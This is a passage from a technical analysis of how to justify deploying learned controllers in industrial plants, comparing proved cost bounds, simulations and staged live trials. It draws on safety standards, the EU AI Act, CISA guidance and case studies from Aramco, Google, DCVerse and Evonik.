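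The safety case for the learned controller depends on interlocks. For each hazard, engineers have to show that an interlock exists, that it works without the learned controller's sensors, software and network, and that it acts in time. They can test this by commanding the worst action the controller can send and checking whether the interlock responds. The cost bound only gives the owner a reason to expect an acceptable energy bill, and the safety case is equally strong without it.

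A separate interlock can still become less effective under a new controller, because the risk depends on how often the interlock has to act. If it fails one time in ten and the old practice needed it once in ten years, it fails to stop the hazard about once a century. If the learned controller needs it once a year, it fails to stop the hazard about once a decade, even though the interlock is unchanged and energy use may have fallen. The engineers should therefore count how often the interlocks act and return to the old practice after any activation they cannot explain.

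Another remedy is to correct dangerous commands before an interlock has to act. In September 2026, the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported on a Hitachi guardrail for AI that controls machines. The guardrail checks each command against conditions such as stopping distance and changes the command only as much as necessary. If no change is enough, a safety device independent of the AI stops the machine. In a simulation of automated vehicles moving among people, the guardrail produced 89% fewer excessive stops than conventional emergency stopping.

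### What standards and law ask for

IEC 61508, whose integrity levels the previous section used for comparison, is the international standard for protective functions. According to CISA, functional safety concerns electrical and programmable safety systems that protect people only if they operate correctly. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both standards concern how reliably a function such as an emergency shutdown works, so a bound on average energy cost is not evidence of compliance with either.

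*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The chilled-water plant is an example of the last. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not set requirements.

Its successor is a technical specification in several parts, TS 22440, the first of which is titled "Requirements". According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope has not changed. Work is still under way, and ISO/IEC lists the comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, as having closed on 11 April 2026. The series does not cover operating cost, so it is unlikely to give a cost bound any formal role.

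The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest obligations on high-risk systems. The European Commission's list of these systems includes the safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An office building's chilled-water plant is not on the list, but the cooling of a large data centre might count as part of critical digital infrastructure.

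These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It leaves machinery to the separate machinery regulation, with equivalent requirements due by 2 August 2028.

The same regulation changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system meant solely to optimise performance does not have that purpose. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also exclude systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost.

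But a component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that this can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. For example, an energy-saving controller could be a safety component if nothing else would stop it from overheating a room full of batteries.

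The Commission's draft examples suggest how an owner might show that a controller is not a safety component. A system that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid has no direct safety function, because the core safety functions are handled separately, but an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network does meet the definition. The classification therefore depends on whether independent protection exists, which a cost bound cannot establish. If a controller did count as high-risk, its provider might cite a bound when documenting performance, but the Act does not require one.

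CISA's voluntary guidance is the most directly relevant to an owner. It advises testing AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware, and only then in production. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises them to log the AI's decisions under its own identity and to plan how to bypass or replace it when it fails.

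The guidance calls for tests, thresholds and oversight rather than a proof about cost, but a bound could still be useful. CISA tells owners to assess the business case for AI before adopting it, and a proved limit on extra cost would be good evidence for that assessment. The guidance also calls for continuous checks that performance meets requirements, and the slack provides a number for those checks. The chilled-water example fits easily with the advice on human control, since an operator can confirm one decision each morning, though confirming one every five minutes would be much harder.

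CISA also notes that current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. So for now, keeping AI out of the protective functions is simpler.

### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

At Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant, several reinforcement-learning agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied the system. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out of the solution.

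Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant and used it to train the agents and evaluate their reliability. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers exposed the agents to a wide range of disturbances and checked whether they remained stable and behaved properly near operating limits. The agents then took over the unit one subsection at a time, in three phases. They work through the plant's existing control system, which leaves its safety functions and interlocks in place.

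Yokogawa reports that the plant uses 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervene much less often. These are initial results from the supplier, which says a detailed evaluation is still in progress. It does not explain how it separated the agents' effect from changes in weather or feed gas. Neither account includes a proved bound on cost. The interlocks are the strongest part of the published safety argument. However, the agents control the unit autonomously, the kind of arrangement that CISA told owners to limit in guidance published five weeks later.

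### Google's trials without a simulator

In Google's chiller-plant trials, Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller. Their main evidence before live use came from tests of the fitted model, including the half-degree changes described earlier. The building management system, which passes commands to the equipment, had its own safety checks and could modify an unsafe action. They also had the system adapted so that control could switch safely between the old rules and the learned controller.

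Turning the facility managers' knowledge into limits for the controller was slow. It produced 59 limits on actions, which the controller could never break, and 24 on measurements such as temperatures, which it had to predict. Some combinations of limits permitted no action, so the engineers had to ask the managers which limits they needed. The learned controller and the old rules broke the measurement limits at similar rates.

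Most of the evidence on cost came from the live trial. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. This is a fair way to measure a saving, and much more convincing than a comparison with last year's bills. But the trial took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the saving was smaller at high temperature and load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about cost in a heatwave.

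Luo and colleagues report no proved bound on cost. A bound would have been hard to use because they refitted the controller every day, and a bound on one day's version would not have applied to the next.

### A digital twin and a dashboard

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing every action on a digital twin before it reaches the plant. A digital twin is a simulation that is continually updated with measurements from the real equipment, in this case a data centre's cooling system. The method trains several controllers on the twin and discards those that waste energy or break operating limits. In operation, each remaining controller proposes an action, the twin predicts its effects, and the method moves unsafe actions into the safe range. An expert can then approve the chosen action, change it or fall back on a cautious controller.

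The best controller used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and always kept temperature and humidity within limits. This test also ran on the twin, so the saving is a prediction about the plant. The twin's predictions of total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average, almost half of the predicted saving. Errors that affect both controllers equally would cancel, but the learned controller consistently chose colder chilled water than the rules, so the saving depends on the twin being accurate at those temperatures. Testing a controller on the twin it was trained on cannot reveal whether the twin is accurate there. In the energy-system trial described at the start, the learned controller's advantage in a calibrated simulation disappeared on the real equipment.

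DCVerse is the only one of these four cases with a theorem. Zhang and colleagues quote bounds on the difference between a policy's performance in a model and in reality, and argue that updating the twin will tighten them, but they do not calculate the bounds for the data centre. One term has the same form as Hossain and colleagues' allowance for a changed plant, but uses the twin's largest error in the transition probabilities instead of the change in the plant. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, that term alone is 198 times the largest single-step reward, while the highest possible total is 100 times that reward. The largest error cannot be inferred from the average error in predicted power, because it depends on the worst state and action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still lacks a complete theory.

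In November 2026, the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that the German chemical company Evonik has models at its Marl and Antwerp sites that recommend operating conditions within seconds, using more than a million precomputed simulations. The models combine machine learning with equations for the chemistry and heat of the process. In the published method, operators review each recommendation and make the final decision before adjusting the plant.

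A distillation unit began using a dashboard based on these models in late 2024. Its daily steam use then fell by an average of 6%, and the product stayed within specification. The report mentions no proved bound. The 6% figure comes from comparing steam use before and after the dashboard was introduced, so other changes at the unit could have contributed.

Evonik is developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically. Its operators' reviews could provide some of the evidence for that step, because every recommendation they accept adds a new action to the logs. But operators' unrecorded knowledge could bias this evidence, as it did with the rattling pump. Applying a random half of the recommendations they consider acceptable would avoid this bias within that group.

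### Bounds, simulations and trials compared

None of the four projects based its decision on a proved cost bound, which is understandable for controllers of this size. Luo and colleagues' controller set 12 quantities every five minutes, and with the methods available a bound on it would have been too loose to rule out any outcome. Simulation followed by a staged trial, with interlocks in place and the old controller ready to take over, is better evidence for such a controller than a theorem whose allowance exceeds the largest possible cost.

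A bound has advantages when the change is small. An auditor can repeat the chilled-water calculation from 600 rows of data and one formula, and can question each premise separately. Auditing a simulator means judging hundreds of modelling choices, any of which could matter at a temperature the plant has never used. The bound is also available before the controller first runs the plant and, unlike a predicted saving, it limits how much extra energy a trial is expected to use. With a slack of 8 kWh a day, a 90-day trial would on average use at most 720 kWh more than past practice, which is less than the plant uses in a day.

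Simulation is better suited to rare events. If a pump fails once in ten years, there is an 85% chance that 600 days of records contain no such failure. In a simulator, engineers can make the pump fail as often as they like. They can also start from conditions nobody would deliberately create on the real plant, as the engineers at Fadhili did to test how the agents behaved near operating limits.

A live trial measures how the two controllers compare on the real plant. It includes the effects of delays, faulty sensors and operators' reactions to the new controller, some of which may be missing from both the logs and a simulator. It also needs relatively little data if the owner accepts ordinary statistics instead of a proof. On the example plant, 90 days split randomly between the two controllers would measure the difference in energy use to within about 21 kWh a day, or 2.6% of daily use,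 if the daily errors are independent and roughly normal. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which does not assume normal errors, would give a margin of about 266 kWh, a third of daily use, because it allows for extreme days that may never occur.

A sensible order for the chilled-water plant would be to check the interlocks, compute the bound, test the controller against simulated faults, and then start a trial that an operator can stop. If the bound is too loose, the owner can still run the trial, but should admit that its possible cost is unknown and begin with a smaller change or a shorter period.

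Choosing the temperature at random is useful even before there is a controller to test. It costs little when operators have no preference, and it removes the need for the two assumptions that are hardest to support from logs, namely that the engineers know how β chose its actions and that no hidden knowledge influenced the choice. Engineers could later use data from the same 600 days to test any rule for choosing between 6 and 7.5 °C, provided nobody used those days to design the rule, though each further test adds to the overall failure probability.
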